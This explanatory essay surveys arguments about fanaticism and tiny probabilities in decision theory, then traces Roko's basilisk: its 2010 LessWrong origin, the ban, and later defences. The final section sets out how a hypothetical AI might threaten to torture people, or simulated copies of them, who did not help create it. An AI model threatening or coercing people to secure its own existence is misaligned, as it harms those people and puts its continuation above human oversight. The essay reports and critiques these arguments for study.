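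Beckstead and Thomas show that timidity has odd results, though it sounds like the easiest of these to accept. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of switching on and saving 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to adjust it so that, if it switches on, it has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 1% chance of saving 999. This is obviously an improvement. The engineer then offers to raise the 10,000 to 100,000 and lower the 999 to 998, which is another obvious improvement. After 1,000 such adjustments, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving an unimaginable number of lives and otherwise saves nobody. A timid person who thinks nothing could make up for the drop from 10% to 9.9% has to reject at least one adjustment, even though, if the machine switches on, that adjustment would almost certainly save ten times as many lives and at worst save one fewer.

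The tickets also work in reverse, with years of suffering. Suppose someone has a less than one in a billion trillion chance of suffering for the longest period in the table. The devil repeatedly offers to make the suffering a tenth as long in exchange for making it about 0.1% more likely. Each deal looks good, but after 50,000 of them the person faces a year of suffering for certain. Beckstead and Thomas think it is especially implausible to refuse these deals, because further years of a bad life do not seem to become less bad. If they are right, the case for fanaticism is at least as strong for disasters as for prizes.

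Wilkinson uses the same kind of sequence with lives saved, but grants that some people would rather refuse one trade than become fanatics, so he adds a dilemma. Suppose someone thinks that no prize with a certain tiny probability is better than saving a large number of lives for sure. If they make an exception when the sure option saves fewer lives, multiplying all the stakes by the same number can reverse their ranking, although the choice has the same structure. If they make no exception, there must be two probabilities, as close together as one likes, such that an almost worthless prize at the higher one is no worse than an astronomical prize at the lower one.

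Beckstead and Thomas do not endorse recklessness, which has problems of its own. Anyone who prefers a tiny chance of a huge finite prize to a sure good should also prefer the same tiny chance of an infinite prize, since the infinite prize is better. A fanatic about finite prizes therefore ends up, like Pascal, preferring any chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward.

Another problem comes from the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 units if this happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. The chances are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, so each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, and the total is infinite. A fanatic must accept the strange conclusion that some game of this kind, perhaps with bigger prizes, is better than every prize it could yield, so its result is certain to disappoint.

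### Ancient Egypt and distant galaxies

Some of the most discussed arguments for fanaticism concern people whom nobody can now help or harm. They are based on an idea from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist. Some philosophers have suggested that the best outcome is the one with the highest average well-being. On that view, whether it is good to have a child depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because their happiness counts toward the average. Critics find this absurd, since having a child makes no difference to the ancient Egyptians.

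Beckstead and Thomas argue that people who reject fanaticism have a similar problem. Suppose one act has a 99.9% chance of creating a million happy lives, while another has a 0.1% chance of creating only one. The first act is obviously better. Now suppose one extra happy life may have existed in ancient Egypt, and that it existed in exactly those cases where the first act would succeed.

| Happy lives | 99.9% chance | 0.1% chance |
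|---|---|---|
| First act | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Second act | 0 | 1 |
| Ancient Egypt, whichever act one chooses | 1 | 0 |
| First act plus Egypt | 1,000,001 | 0 |
| Second act plus Egypt | 1 | 1 |

If the Egyptian life is irrelevant, the first act must still be better when we include it. The last two rows are then like one of the devil's trades, which offers a slightly lower chance of a far larger number. We can build a similar table for every trade in the sequence. Anyone who refuses a trade must therefore let an unaffected life in Egypt change which act is better.

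This argument assumes that adding the same unaffected lives to two options never changes which is better. Russell shows that this assumption is too strong, using a mathematical result that Zachary Goodsell had applied to population ethics. The assumption leads to problems in the St Petersburg game.

In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson uses two tickets to explain the trouble. The heads ticket lets its owner play the St Petersburg game if a coin toss lands heads, and the tails ticket does so if the same toss lands tails. The tickets are equally good. Now suppose a distant galaxy will receive exactly what the heads ticket would pay. Choosing the heads ticket then doubles the bet on heads, while choosing the tails ticket guarantees that one of the two places gets to play.

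| Total prize | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance with the heads ticket | ½ | 0 | ¼ | ⅛ | 1/16 |
| Chance with the tails ticket | 0 | ½ | ¼ | ⅛ | 1/16 |

The pattern continues for larger prizes. The only difference is that the tails ticket has a ½ chance of 2 where the heads ticket has a ½ chance of nothing, so the tails ticket is now better. Adding the same thing to two equally good options has made one better than the other, which violates the principle. Wilkinson accepts that the original argument fails.

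### Uncertainty about the past

Wilkinson thinks a narrower principle still holds. Unaffected events should make no difference when they are independent of the choice, meaning that knowing how an act turned out would tell us nothing about them. The examples of the Egyptian life and the distant galaxy both fail this condition. Real events in ancient Egypt usually meet it, and Wilkinson had already described an argument that needs only this narrower principle.

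Suppose a safe act would save one life, and a risky act has a one in a thousand chance of saving an enormous number. Suppose also that we are very unsure how much good there was in ancient Egypt. For any given level of total good in history, the safe act makes the difference between missing that level and reaching it only if everything else falls short by one life or less. The risky act has a one in a thousand chance of making the difference even if everything else falls much further short.

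If the uncertainty is spread widely enough, near misses are so rare that the risky act has the better chance of reaching any given level. Even cautious people usually agree that such an option is better. But someone who rejects fanaticism may have to say that the risky act is no better once we know what happened in Egypt. The right choice would then depend on how unsure we are about ancient history.

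The uncertainty has to be very large. In Wilkinson's main example, its scale must be at least the value of the safe act divided by the probability that the risky act succeeds. If the safe act saves one life, that is 1,000 lives when the chance is one in a thousand and a billion lives when it is one in a billion. Extreme values must also be much more likely than on an ordinary bell curve. Wilkinson accepts that we may know too much about Egypt for this to apply. However, Christian Tarsney argues that uncertainty about life on other planets does meet these conditions, at least for risky acts with at least a one-in-a-billion chance of success. If so, people who reject fanaticism would still have to accept many long shots.

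Wilkinson's Indology argument adds the assumption that the uncertainty could be removed. Suppose it is about events in the Indus Valley Civilisation, which lasted from about 3300 to 1300 BCE, and years of digging could settle it. (Indology is the study of India's history and culture.) Someone who rejects fanaticism knows that they would judge the risky act no better than the safe one whatever they found. Yet before digging, they must say that the risky act is better. It seems irrational to hold a view when one already knows that any further evidence would change it.

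Russell replies that the general principle behind this argument also conflicts with fanaticism. For example, two separate St Petersburg games are equally good before anyone plays. If a fanatic then learns that the first game has paid 16 units, the second, still unplayed, looks better, and it would have looked better whatever the first had paid. So fanatics can also know in advance that they will change their minds.

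Wilkinson answers that the cases differ. Whatever the archaeologists found, the choice would still be between the same safe act and the same risky act, with the same amount of past good added to both. With the two games, each result creates a different choice, such as one between 4 units and a game, or one between 16 units and a game. He requires people to be consistent only when the choice stays the same apart from an equal amount added to both options.

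This is a real difference, so the narrower principle is not ad hoc. But Wilkinson acknowledges that it proves much more than fanaticism. Together with the rule that an option is better if it gives a better chance of reaching every level of value, it supports almost everything that expected value theory recommends. For example, it implies that it would be wrong to prefer saving 10 lives for certain to a 50% chance of saving 21. People who think some caution is reasonable here have grounds to reject the principle. Russell does not claim to know whether fanaticism is true, and concludes that every consistent view is very strange.

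### A rescue at sea

Kowalczyk's argument in *Saving Fanaticism* uses a case in which a volcano threatens two islands and the only rescue boat can go to just one. The boat is certain to reach the small island, which has one person on it. It has a one in three chance of reaching the large island, which has four.

Suppose nobody knows which of the five people is on which island, and every arrangement is equally likely. Each person has a 1/5 chance of being on the small island, so sending the boat there gives each a 1/5 = 3/15 chance of rescue. Each has a 4/5 chance of being on the large island, so sending it there gives each a 4/5 × 1/3 = 4/15 chance. All five people have a better chance of rescue if the boat goes to the large island. Kowalczyk argues that learning their names should not change this, because it does not matter who is saved.

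The same reasoning works for much smaller probabilities. If two billion people lived on the large island and the boat had only a one in a billion chance of reaching it, heading there would double everyone's chance of rescue, even though the boat would almost certainly save nobody.

This may be the most persuasive argument for fanaticism, because each person only has to prefer a higher chance of survival to a lower one, and nobody has to weigh a tiny chance of a huge prize for themselves. But the argument covers only rescues in which every death is equally bad, and it shows which outcome is better, not what the captain ought to do. Its assumptions also contradict one another if infinitely many people might exist. Kowalczyk suggests that "better" may have no single precise meaning in such cases, and that fanaticism about rescues would be true on every reasonable way of making it precise.

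### Why a fanatic could still refuse the mugger

A fanatic believes that, for any probability, however small, a big enough prize would be worth a sacrifice. This belief does not settle how likely any particular prize is. Kowalczyk imagines a reliable expert who says that a small donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives. The expected number of lives saved is 1.25, which is better than saving one life for certain.

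But even good estimates have a margin of error. If this one could be wrong by as little as 1 in 100 quadrillion, the expected number of lives saved could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25. Even someone who accepts fanaticism could then reasonably doubt that the donation is better than saving one life.

A mugger with a story about magic is a much less reliable source than this expert. If doubling the promised reward makes the promise less than half as likely to be true, the bigger promise gives Pascal less reason to pay.

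## The view that the smallest probabilities can be ignored

Doubts about the mugger's honesty may justify Pascal in keeping his wallet, but they don't refute the fanatic's principle. Many people would instead refuse because they think a chance of one in 10 quadrillion should not decide anything, however much is at stake. Some would treat such a chance as zero, while others would limit how good or bad an outcome can be. A more recent proposal replaces the rule of maximising expected value with a weaker rule that often allows people to turn down a long shot but doesn't require them to.

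### The St Petersburg game

The idea of ignoring small probabilities goes back to the St Petersburg game, which the Basel mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli described in a letter of 1713. His version used a die, and Gabriel Cramer replaced it with a coin in 1728. If the prizes are in dollars, starting at $2, each possible prize adds $1 to the expected value, so someone who maximises expected money should pay any price to play once. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* notes that the player has a 75% chance of winning $4 or less. Bernoulli thought nobody sensible would pay even 20 coins.

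One might reply that no casino could afford the larger prizes. If the bank has about a billion dollars, the game is worth only $30. But if the player gives even a tiny credence to the bank's promise to pay any prize in full, the expected value is infinite again, as in Pascal's wager.

Bernoulli's own answer, in a letter of 1714, was that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. The large prizes then drop out of the sum, and the game has a modest price.

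### Buffon's threshold and Monton's defence

In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed that a reasonable person can ignore any chance below 1 in 10,000. According to the mortality tables of his day, a 56-year-old man had a 1 in 10,189 chance of dying within the next 24 hours, and Buffon observed that men of that age do not worry about dying today. In the St Petersburg game, the chance that the first head comes on the 13th toss is 1 in 8,192, and the chance that it comes on the 14th is 1 in 16,384, so under Buffon's threshold only the first 13 tosses count and the game is worth $13.

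The modern defence of this approach is Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), which named it Nicolausian discounting. He argues that people who maximise expected utility will, in some situations, needlessly and almost certainly end up "poor and on death's door". Monton would lower very small probabilities to zero before calculating expected utility, whatever the stakes.

Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, illustrates the worry with a story in which Satan offers to toss a biased coin. If it lands heads, he will create an unimaginable number of happy planets. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer terribly for fifty years, after which he will return with the same offer. He can make 20 million offers before the Sun destroys the Earth, and the chance that any of them succeeds is one in a googolplex, which is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros. Someone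 who maximises expected value accepts every time, and humanity almost certainly suffers for a billion years.

People often defend maximising expected value by saying that it works best in the long run, since wins and losses average out. In Kosonen's story, they almost certainly never average out, even over a long run. This is a good reason to doubt the defence, but it doesn't help us decide where to put a threshold or what the threshold should apply to.

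### Splitting a risk into pieces

A 1% chance of a flood is a hundred times Buffon's threshold. But if the water could reach any of 200 equally likely heights, each height has a one in 20,000 chance, which is below the threshold. If the homeowner treats each height as a separate outcome, he will ignore all of them, and therefore the flood. The problem is even worse in a lottery with a million tickets, where every possible result is too unlikely to count, although one of them must happen.

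A discounter could avoid this by using what philosophers call tail discounting, which means ranking the outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the two ends of the list, up to a total probability of, say, 0.01% at each end. The homeowner then ignores only the two worst heights, which have a combined probability of 0.01%, and still counts the other 198. The result no longer depends on how finely anyone divides the range of flood heights.

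*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) describes other odd effects of excluding small probabilities. People who exclude them become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a small risk of something bad and the same risk of something far worse. They would see no reason to take even a free precaution. If they used the ignored outcomes to break ties, they would accept a free precaution, but they still wouldn't pay a penny for it.

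### Small risks that add up

Small risks accumulate, as they do for someone who crosses the road every day without looking. Buffon's 56-year-old man has about a 3.5% chance of dying within a year, and he would be foolish to ignore that chance when deciding whether to buy life insurance.

The same thing happens across a population. Suppose a million drivers each skip a brake check, and each skipped check has an independent one in 100,000 chance of killing someone. Each driver's risk is below Buffon's threshold, yet about ten people will die. Aviation regulators would make a similar mistake if they applied his threshold to each flight, since the catastrophic failures they try to prevent are much less likely than that.

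Kosonen calls such conflicts "each-we dilemmas". A discounter could respond by applying the threshold to what people do together, or to a whole policy. The drivers would then consider the ten deaths, and the man would consider the year as a whole. This handles both cases well, but the discounter must then decide which people and choices to group together. If the group is large enough, many long shots that the discounter wanted to ignore could become likely enough to count.

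Small risks don't add up in the same way when the threat comes from a single powerful being. The drivers' risks are separate, so more drivers make a death more likely. But more people ignoring the being doesn't make it more likely to exist. If the chance that it exists is one in a trillion, the chance that it punishes anyone for ignoring it is at most one in a trillion, even if a million people do so. A larger number of possible victims still means that more people could be harmed, but the probability that the being harms any of them remains negligible.

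### Trades that leave a discounter worse off

Someone who uses Buffon's threshold can also lose out through a series of trades. Suppose they can choose between a safe ticket that gives one happy day for certain and a risky ticket that has a one in 5,000 chance of giving a million happy days. Since one in 5,000 is above the threshold, they prefer the risky ticket, which is worth an expected 200 days.

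Now suppose both tickets are valid only if a ten-sided die lands on 1. The risky ticket's chance falls to one in 50,000, so the discounter treats it as worthless and prefers the safe ticket. But if the die lands on 1, the discounter will want the risky ticket again.

A trader could exploit this change of mind. The discounter starts with the risky ticket and pays a small fee to exchange it for the safe one. If the die lands on 1, the discounter pays another fee to change back. If it lands on anything else, both tickets are worthless and the discounter has lost the first fee. Keeping the original ticket would have been better in every case.

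A discounter who foresees this could refuse the first exchange, but that doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the discounter already has the safe ticket and can exchange it for the risky one for free after the die is rolled. Knowing that they would make the exchange, the discounter pays to remove the option. They could have had the same result for free by keeping the safe ticket after the roll.

Decision theorists call such a trap a money pump. This one works because the discounter's preference between two options changes when both become conditional on the same event, which violates the Independence principle. Kosonen concludes that the pump is a difficult challenge for anyone who wants to discount small probabilities.

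Discounters could reply that they would make a plan at the start and stick to it. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) doubts that this is rational. Sticking to a plan makes sense when the temptation to abandon it comes from weakness of will, but it is harder to see why people should follow a preference they have since changed for good reasons.

Fanatics can fall into traps too. Suppose someone who maximises expected value must choose between two versions of the St Petersburg game that depend on the same coin tosses. One pays double the usual prizes and the other pays four times the usual prizes. The second is certain to pay more, but it also lets the player exchange the prize, after seeing it, for a new game with the usual prizes. Every prize is finite and a new game has infinite expected value, so the player knows they would always exchange. They therefore choose the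 version that pays double, and get half of what they would have had by choosing the other and keeping the prize.

Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* uses this kind of comparison to defend people who reject fanaticism. Barrett argues that some objections apply only to the less plausible ways of rejecting it, and that fanatics face the remaining difficulties too. The money pumps only partly support this, because the trap for discounters needs just two tickets and a die, while the trap for fanatics needs a game with no upper limit on its prizes.

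### Small chances and small differences

Most precautions against a catastrophe slightly change a probability that is already substantial. Suppose the chance of human extinction is 10% and an act would lower it by one in a trillion. Tail discounting ignores only the most extreme 0.01% of outcomes, so it still counts most of the 10% and the reduction too. If the stakes are high enough, the discounter must make the same sacrifices as the fanatic.

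The same is true of someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that a punishing being exists but only a one in a trillion chance that obeying it would help. The outcome they fear is too likely to ignore, so an ordinary threshold gives them no reason to ignore the tiny difference that obedience makes.

Tarsney shows that discounters who ignore small differences as well as small probabilities have circular preferences. For example, a wheel might have 2,000 equally likely slots, each worth 10,000 happy days, and a person might ignore any loss that has less than a one in 1,000 chance of mattering. Someone offers to add one day to every slot and take 2,000 days from the first slot. The person accepts, because 1,999 slots get better and the loss in the first slot has only a one in 2,000 chance of mattering. The next offer adds another day to every slot and takes 2,000 days from the second slot, and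 so on around the wheel. After 2,000 offers, every slot has gained and lost 2,000 days, so the last wheel is identical to the first, even though the person preferred each new wheel to the one before.

Cibinel (2023) presents a similar dilemma for Nicolausian discounting. Any precise version of the view either gives verdicts like the fanatic's or produces circular preferences, and letting the threshold vary with the context does not help. Someone could accept the circular preferences, especially since a smaller threshold makes the cycle longer and harder to exploit, but they are a serious drawback for a view whose main attraction was common sense.

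### A limit on how bad an outcome can be

Another approach counts every probability but limits how much the stakes can be worth. Cramer suggested this for money in 1728, writing that a sensible man would get no more pleasure from a larger sum than from 10 or 20 million coins. If winning more than about $17 million is no better than winning that amount, the St Petersburg game is worth $25. The economist Kenneth Arrow later argued that a rational person's utilities must have a limit, since otherwise someone could always restore the paradox by offering larger prizes.

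Bounded utility is the view that there is some number that no outcome's utility can exceed, and another that it cannot fall below. An outcome does not have to reach the limit. Suppose that the badness of killing *n* people is

1,000,000 × *n* ÷ (*n* + 1,000,000).

More deaths are always worse, but the total never reaches a million units. Now suppose a mugger threatens to kill a vast number of people unless Pascal hands over money that would otherwise save one life through a charity. Paying costs about 1 unit. If there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that paying would prevent the killings, the expected benefit is less than

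1,000,000 ÷ 10 quadrillion = one ten-billionth of a unit.

Pascal should refuse, and the mugger cannot change this by threatening more people.

The table shows what this limit does to the weight of each further death.

| People killed | Total badness | Badness of one more death |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 million | 500,000 | 0.25 |
| 1 billion | 999,001 | 0.000001 |
| 1 trillion | 999,999 | 0.000000000001 |

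Near the limit, additional victims hardly count. Preventing a rise from a billion deaths to a trillion is worth 998 units, about the same as saving the first thousand people. A defender can reply that utility only measures how much weight an outcome should get in a risky choice. On this view, the trillionth death is as great a loss as the first, but a person should accept almost no additional risk to prevent it.

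That reply does not remove the practical problem. Kosonen shows that, if the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's well-being, a limit on utility can rank an option above an alternative even when it is better for nobody and worse for some people. Suppose one plan has a 99% chance of saving all of two billion people, and another is certain to save one billion of them, chosen at random. If the formula above also measures the value of saving lives, the first plan scores about 989,500 and the second about 999,000. The second plan ranks higher, although it cuts every person's chance of survival from 99% to 50%.

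Defenders could reply that the limit is far too low. Raising it to 10 trillion units gives the right answer about the two plans, and Pascal would still refuse the mugger, because the expected benefit of paying would be at most 0.001 units. But if the chance that paying would help were one in a trillion, the expected benefit could be as much as 10 units, and Pascal might have to pay. A higher limit therefore gives better answers about large disasters, but makes Pascal more likely to give in to threats that are slightly more believable.

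### Stochastic dominance

One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value, and more likely to reach at least one. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2019) gives the example of two tickets for the same coin toss, one paying $1 for heads and the other $2 for tails. Each has a 50% chance of paying at least $1, but only the second has any chance of paying $2, so the second dominates. The first ticket still pays more if the coin lands heads.

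Almost all decision theorists agree that it is irrational to choose a dominated option. Tarsney proposes, more controversially, that rationality requires nothing else when the outcomes are uncertain. Pascal may then keep his wallet, because neither option dominates the other. Paying the mugger gives a better chance of an enormous reward, but keeping the wallet gives a better chance of at least one happy day. Unlike discounting, this view also allows him to pay.

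On its own, the rule is too permissive, since it would let someone choose a 51% chance of saving 10 lives over a 50% chance of saving 1,000, because the first option is slightly more likely to save anyone at all. Tarsney's solution is to include background uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about how much good and bad there is in the parts of the world the choice does not affect. Wilkinson uses the same kind of uncertainty in the argument about ancient Egypt to make long shots look better. But however much background uncertainty there is, the rule still lets a person refuse some long shots.

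Suppose someone cares about the total amount of good in the world, and there is a 50% chance that the background total lies within a range one billion lives wide. If extreme totals are also fairly likely, then by Tarsney's approximate rule a long shot dominates saving one life for certain when its probability is greater than about one in a billion. This threshold is the sure benefit divided by the width of the range.

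On this view, once the prize is large enough, making it larger hardly matters. A one in 10 quadrillion chance is far too small to outweigh saving one life, even if the mugger adds another thousand zeros to the promised number.

This explains why a person might have to take a one in a million chance of preventing a disaster but could refuse the mugger. But the dividing line depends on how little we know about distant galaxies and prehistoric animals. If the range were 100 quadrillion lives wide, a person might have to accept even the mugger's offer.

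The rule also gives no ranking when neither option dominates. Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls it absurd to say that neither option is then more rational, and would use stochastic dominance only when expected values give no answer. Tarsney's 2026 book still treats dominance as a requirement but allows a range of attitudes to extreme risks, including bounded utility.

One of the book's examples is the remote possibility that you are carrying a new disease that could wipe out humanity. If the future is valuable enough, maximising expected value might require you to wear full protective equipment to work every day. Tarsney's view can permit you to go without it, while still requiring you to reduce the risk of extinction by much larger amounts when doing so requires little sacrifice.

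### Why a 1% chance still counts

Buffon's threshold is a hundred times smaller than 1%. Some other figures are closer to 1%, but they were meant for different purposes. Jacob Bernoulli, Nicolaus's uncle, wanted magistrates to decide whether a judge needed 99% or 99.9% certainty before treating a claim as proved. A judge could accept 99% as enough to settle a court dispute without thinking that people should ignore a 1% chance of a fire.

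In *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, Neugebauer reports experiments in which people said how much they would pay for shortened versions of the St Petersburg game. They offered no more for versions that allowed more than six tails in a row, and Neugebauer concludes that they ignored chances of one in 64 (about 1.6%) or less. But these were bets for modest sums of money, so they do not show that people would or should ignore a 1% chance of a catastrophe.

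The next table applies the three approaches to a threat of enormous harm, where giving in would result in one death. It uses Buffon's threshold, a utility limit of a million units, and a background range one billion lives wide.

| Chance that giving in prevents the harm | Threshold | Bounded utility | Stochastic dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Counts in full | Worth up to 10,000 lives | Must give in |
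| One in a million | Ignored | Worth at most one life | Must give in |
| One in 10 quadrillion | Ignored | Worth almost nothing | May refuse |

The last column assumes that the condition about extreme background totals holds, and it applies only to someone who cares about the total good in the world. People who care only about their own punishment have much less background uncertainty, so the rule leaves more to their discretion.

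The approaches disagree about a one in a million chance, but none of them treats 1% as too small to count. Someone who thinks obeying a punisher would remove a 1% chance of a terrible punishment therefore cannot use any of them to dismiss that chance. A critic who wants to use them this way must first show that the chance is far smaller than 1%.

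## The argument that a future AI might punish those who did not help it

Roko's basilisk, the argument about a future AI that punishes people for not helping to create it, began with a 2010 post by a web forum user called Roko. A recent defender of the idea wrote that even a 1% chance of being tortured this way was too high to be complacent about.

### Roko's post

Roko published the idea on LessWrong, a community blog founded the year before by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had also named Pascal's mugging. The blog's parent organisation, the Singularity Institute, wanted to make sure the first superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, would be safe. One plan was to give the AI an aim called coherent extrapolated volition, which meant, roughly, working out what humanity would want under ideal conditions and acting on it.

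On 23 July 2010, Roko wrote on LessWrong that an AI of this kind "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors" who knew about threats to humanity's survival but did not give all their disposable income to reducing them. To precommit is to bind oneself in advance to do something, even if one later does not want to. LessWrong later deleted the post, but RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* quotes its central passage.

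This AI was supposed to be benevolent. About 150,000 people die every day, and a good enough AI might save many of them, so each day of delay would mean many deaths it might have prevented. If fear of punishment led donors to give more and the AI arrived sooner, the lives saved might outweigh the suffering of those it punished. Roko called this unjust but "oh-so-very utilitarian". People who had ignored the subject would be safe and might have a wonderful future, but the future might be terrible for the less generous half of those who had tried to help.

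Some donors would die before the AI existed, so it would punish simulated copies of them instead. RationalWiki points out that this threatens only people who believe that a copy of them would be the same person, which is a disputed view. Others might pity the copy but would have no reason to fear for themselves. The AI would not need a copy of anyone who was still alive when it arrived.

Roko also proposed a way out based on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every physically possible outcome happens in some branch of reality. A donor could firmly resolve to give any lottery winnings to AI research, then buy a ticket. The ticket would win in some branch, so the donor would have kept their side of the bargain while spending only the price of a ticket.

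### The deletion and the ban

Yudkowsky replied angrily in the comments. He told Roko that thinking about such blackmailers in detail was the only thing that could give them a motive, and that people should ignore such threats. He deleted the post and the discussion within about four hours. In a notice, he wrote that the post had harmed some readers, and that this was reason enough to remove it even if nothing in it was true, "which is hopefully the case".

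LessWrong banned the topic for about five years. The ban drew attention to the idea, and other websites began to discuss it. One commenter had compared the post to David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", in which images called basilisks kill people who look at them, and in 2011 another user called it "Roko's basilisk". By then Roko had left the site. He returned briefly to say that he wished he had never learned about these ideas, and put the probability of coming to harm through them at about 1 in 500.

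In 2014, Yudkowsky said he had never thought that a well-meaning AI would punish people in this way. He had worried that somebody might turn the argument into a version that worked, and he saw no benefit to anyone in reading it. He has also called removing the post "a huge mistake".

This explanation came four years after the event, and the word "hopefully" in the original notice suggests some doubt at the time. But people can remove something because it might be dangerous without believing that it is, so the ban is weak evidence that Yudkowsky accepted Roko's argument.

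### Common misreadings

In *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015), published after the ban had ended, Rob Bensinger says one misconception is that LessWrong users generally believed the argument. A 2014 article in *Slate* had described them as "freaked out" by it. Bensinger replies that other commenters promptly rejected Roko's main claims, and that anyone with a few points on the site could publish there without anybody's agreement. The ban made the rumour worse because users had little opportunity to explain what they thought.

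RationalWiki, by contrast, reports that some commenters thought just reading the post had made them more likely to be punished. Both accounts could be true, since a few readers could have been worried while most were unconvinced, but neither gives figures.

According to Bensinger, Roko was arguing against building this kind of AI, although people also often assume that he was trying to raise money. Someone who believed that such an AI would punish people who did not give enough might decide to give more, but Roko concluded that nobody should build it. When a commenter said that threats of torture would produce a mob with pitchforks rather than more donations, Roko answered that he was on the mob's side. He wanted the institute to choose an aim for its AI that could not lead it to threaten people who were trying to help.

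The lottery ticket complicates this a little, because it offered donors a way to satisfy the AI. Still, Bensinger notes that the websites describing the basilisk as a fundraising argument never give an example of anyone using it that way.

The confusion persists in a July 2026 blog post, *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, which calls the basilisk a "belief" that comes from Yudkowsky's website. The idea first appeared there, but Yudkowsky rejected it. Comparisons with religion are also common. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018), the anthropologist Beth Singler discusses the basilisk as a case of implicit religion, in which people's commitments take a religious form.

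### The argument step by step

Later versions usually drop the benevolent AI. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a post by a LessWrong user called Horosphere, grants that Roko's original AI is unlikely to exist and replaces it with one that could have almost any aim. For example, an AI whose aim was to fill the universe with paperclips would get more paperclips if it existed than if it didn't. The argument then goes as follows.

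1. A superintelligent AI will probably exist one day.
2. It would prefer to have been created, because it can achieve its aims only if it exists.
3. Some people can foresee that it might punish them for not helping, and some of these people would help in order to avoid the punishment.
4. The AI therefore has a reason to punish those who foresaw this and did not help.
5. It would act on that reason.
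6. Helping would reduce a person's chance of being punished by enough to justify the cost.
7. So anyone who foresees the punishment has a reason to help.

Roko's argument for the AI's motive ends at step 4. The remaining steps are needed because an AI can have a reason to punish people and still not do it, and because obeying is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of punishment enough.

Many people who dismiss the basilisk accept step 1, that a superintelligent AI will probably exist. Step 2 also assumes fairly little, since it doesn't require the AI to have feelings about its own existence. Step 4 is harder to accept, because it assumes the AI would have a reason to punish people when it is too late for the punishment to have any effect.

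### Newcomb's problem and a punishment that comes too late

The threat is meant to get the AI built, so it has no further purpose once the AI exists. Punishing people who didn't help would use resources and could not change what they did. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of an act matter, so the AI would have no reason to punish them. Anyone who was sure that the AI would reason this way could ignore the threat.

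Newcomb's problem, with its predictor and two boxes, is the main reason to doubt that this settles the matter. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, but if the predictor is right 90% of the time, the average winnings are:

- taking only the closed box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000
- taking both boxes: (0.1 × $1,000,000) + $1,000 = $101,000

Philosophers still disagree about which choice is rational. Under timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky set out in 2010, the player should take only the closed box. If the predictor works by accurately simulating the player, the same reasoning happens in the simulation and in the player's head, and it must reach the same answer in both. According to the theory, the player should therefore choose as if deciding for both at once. A player who decides to take only the closed box will find the million in it, because the simulated player made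 the same decision. The theory is incomplete, and Yudkowsky put off stating it formally in his paper.

Horosphere thinks the basilisk may have the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the human as the predictor and the AI as the player.

| | Newcomb's problem | The basilisk |
|---|---|---|
| Who predicts | The predictor | A person alive today |
| Who chooses later | The player | The AI |
| What the choice costs | Giving up $1,000 | The resources used to punish people |
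| What a correct prediction brings | $1 million in the closed box | Help in creating the AI |

A player who gives up the $1,000 gains nothing at that moment, but players disposed to do so usually end up richer. Similarly, the AI would gain nothing at the time by punishing people, but AIs disposed to punish might be more likely to come into existence.

One might object that people are hopeless at predicting a superintelligent AI. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem does not have to be very good. If she is right with probability *a*, players who take only the closed box do better on average when

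*a* × $1,000,000 > (1 − *a*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000,

which is true whenever *a* is greater than 50.05%. If human help were worth far more to the AI than the punishments cost, a prediction slightly better than a guess might be enough.

However, the argument works only if a person's prediction of punishment depends on what the AI will really do. If a worried person would expect punishment, and therefore help, whatever the AI was going to decide, the AI would get the help anyway and could avoid using resources to punish anyone. Yudkowsky argued in 2014 that nobody on Earth knows enough about a future AI to overcome this obstacle.

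In *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, Horosphere answers that a person needs to understand only the AI's reasoning about punishment, which is short and simple. This would work if the AI's decision depended on that reasoning alone. But a superintelligent AI might know of considerations that no human has thought of, and a person today could not tell whether these would change its decision.

An AI might also never come to think in this timeless way. A user called tailcalled accepted that an AI that began with causal decision theory might change itself into one that carries out its threats, so that others would take its future threats seriously. But tailcalled argued that the AI would gain nothing, by its own causal standards, from starting to punish people for what they did before it existed, because those actions would already be in the past.

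Horosphere replied that an AI might learn timeless decision theory before it became superintelligent, or might care about how many possible worlds contain it. Tailcalled answered that learning about a theory is different from adopting it, which seems right. Newcomb's problem gives some reason to think that timeless reasoners do better in certain situations, but an AI could be very powerful without reasoning that way about events before its creation.

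### A recent defence

Horosphere first asked LessWrong users for one clear reason to dismiss acausal extortion, a threat that works only because the victim infers what the threatener would do. The reason had to be more persuasive than the usual reasons for refusing Pascal's mugger. Users raised several objections, but Horosphere found none of them strong enough and published the longer defence a few months later.

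In the original discussion, Horosphere accepted that many of the uncertainties were reassuring, but argued that people shouldn't be complacent even if the chance of being tortured by a superintelligence was 1% rather than 50%. In the later post, Horosphere imagines someone who gives the basilisk a probability of 0.1%, ignores it and turns out to be wrong. Horosphere suggests that this person would probably feel that they had not fully understood the risk.

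Horosphere also estimated the probability difference, or how much a response would change the chance of punishment. Horosphere admitted that such probabilities are very hard to estimate, but thought the difference was almost certainly more than 1 in 1,000 and perhaps more than 1 in 100.

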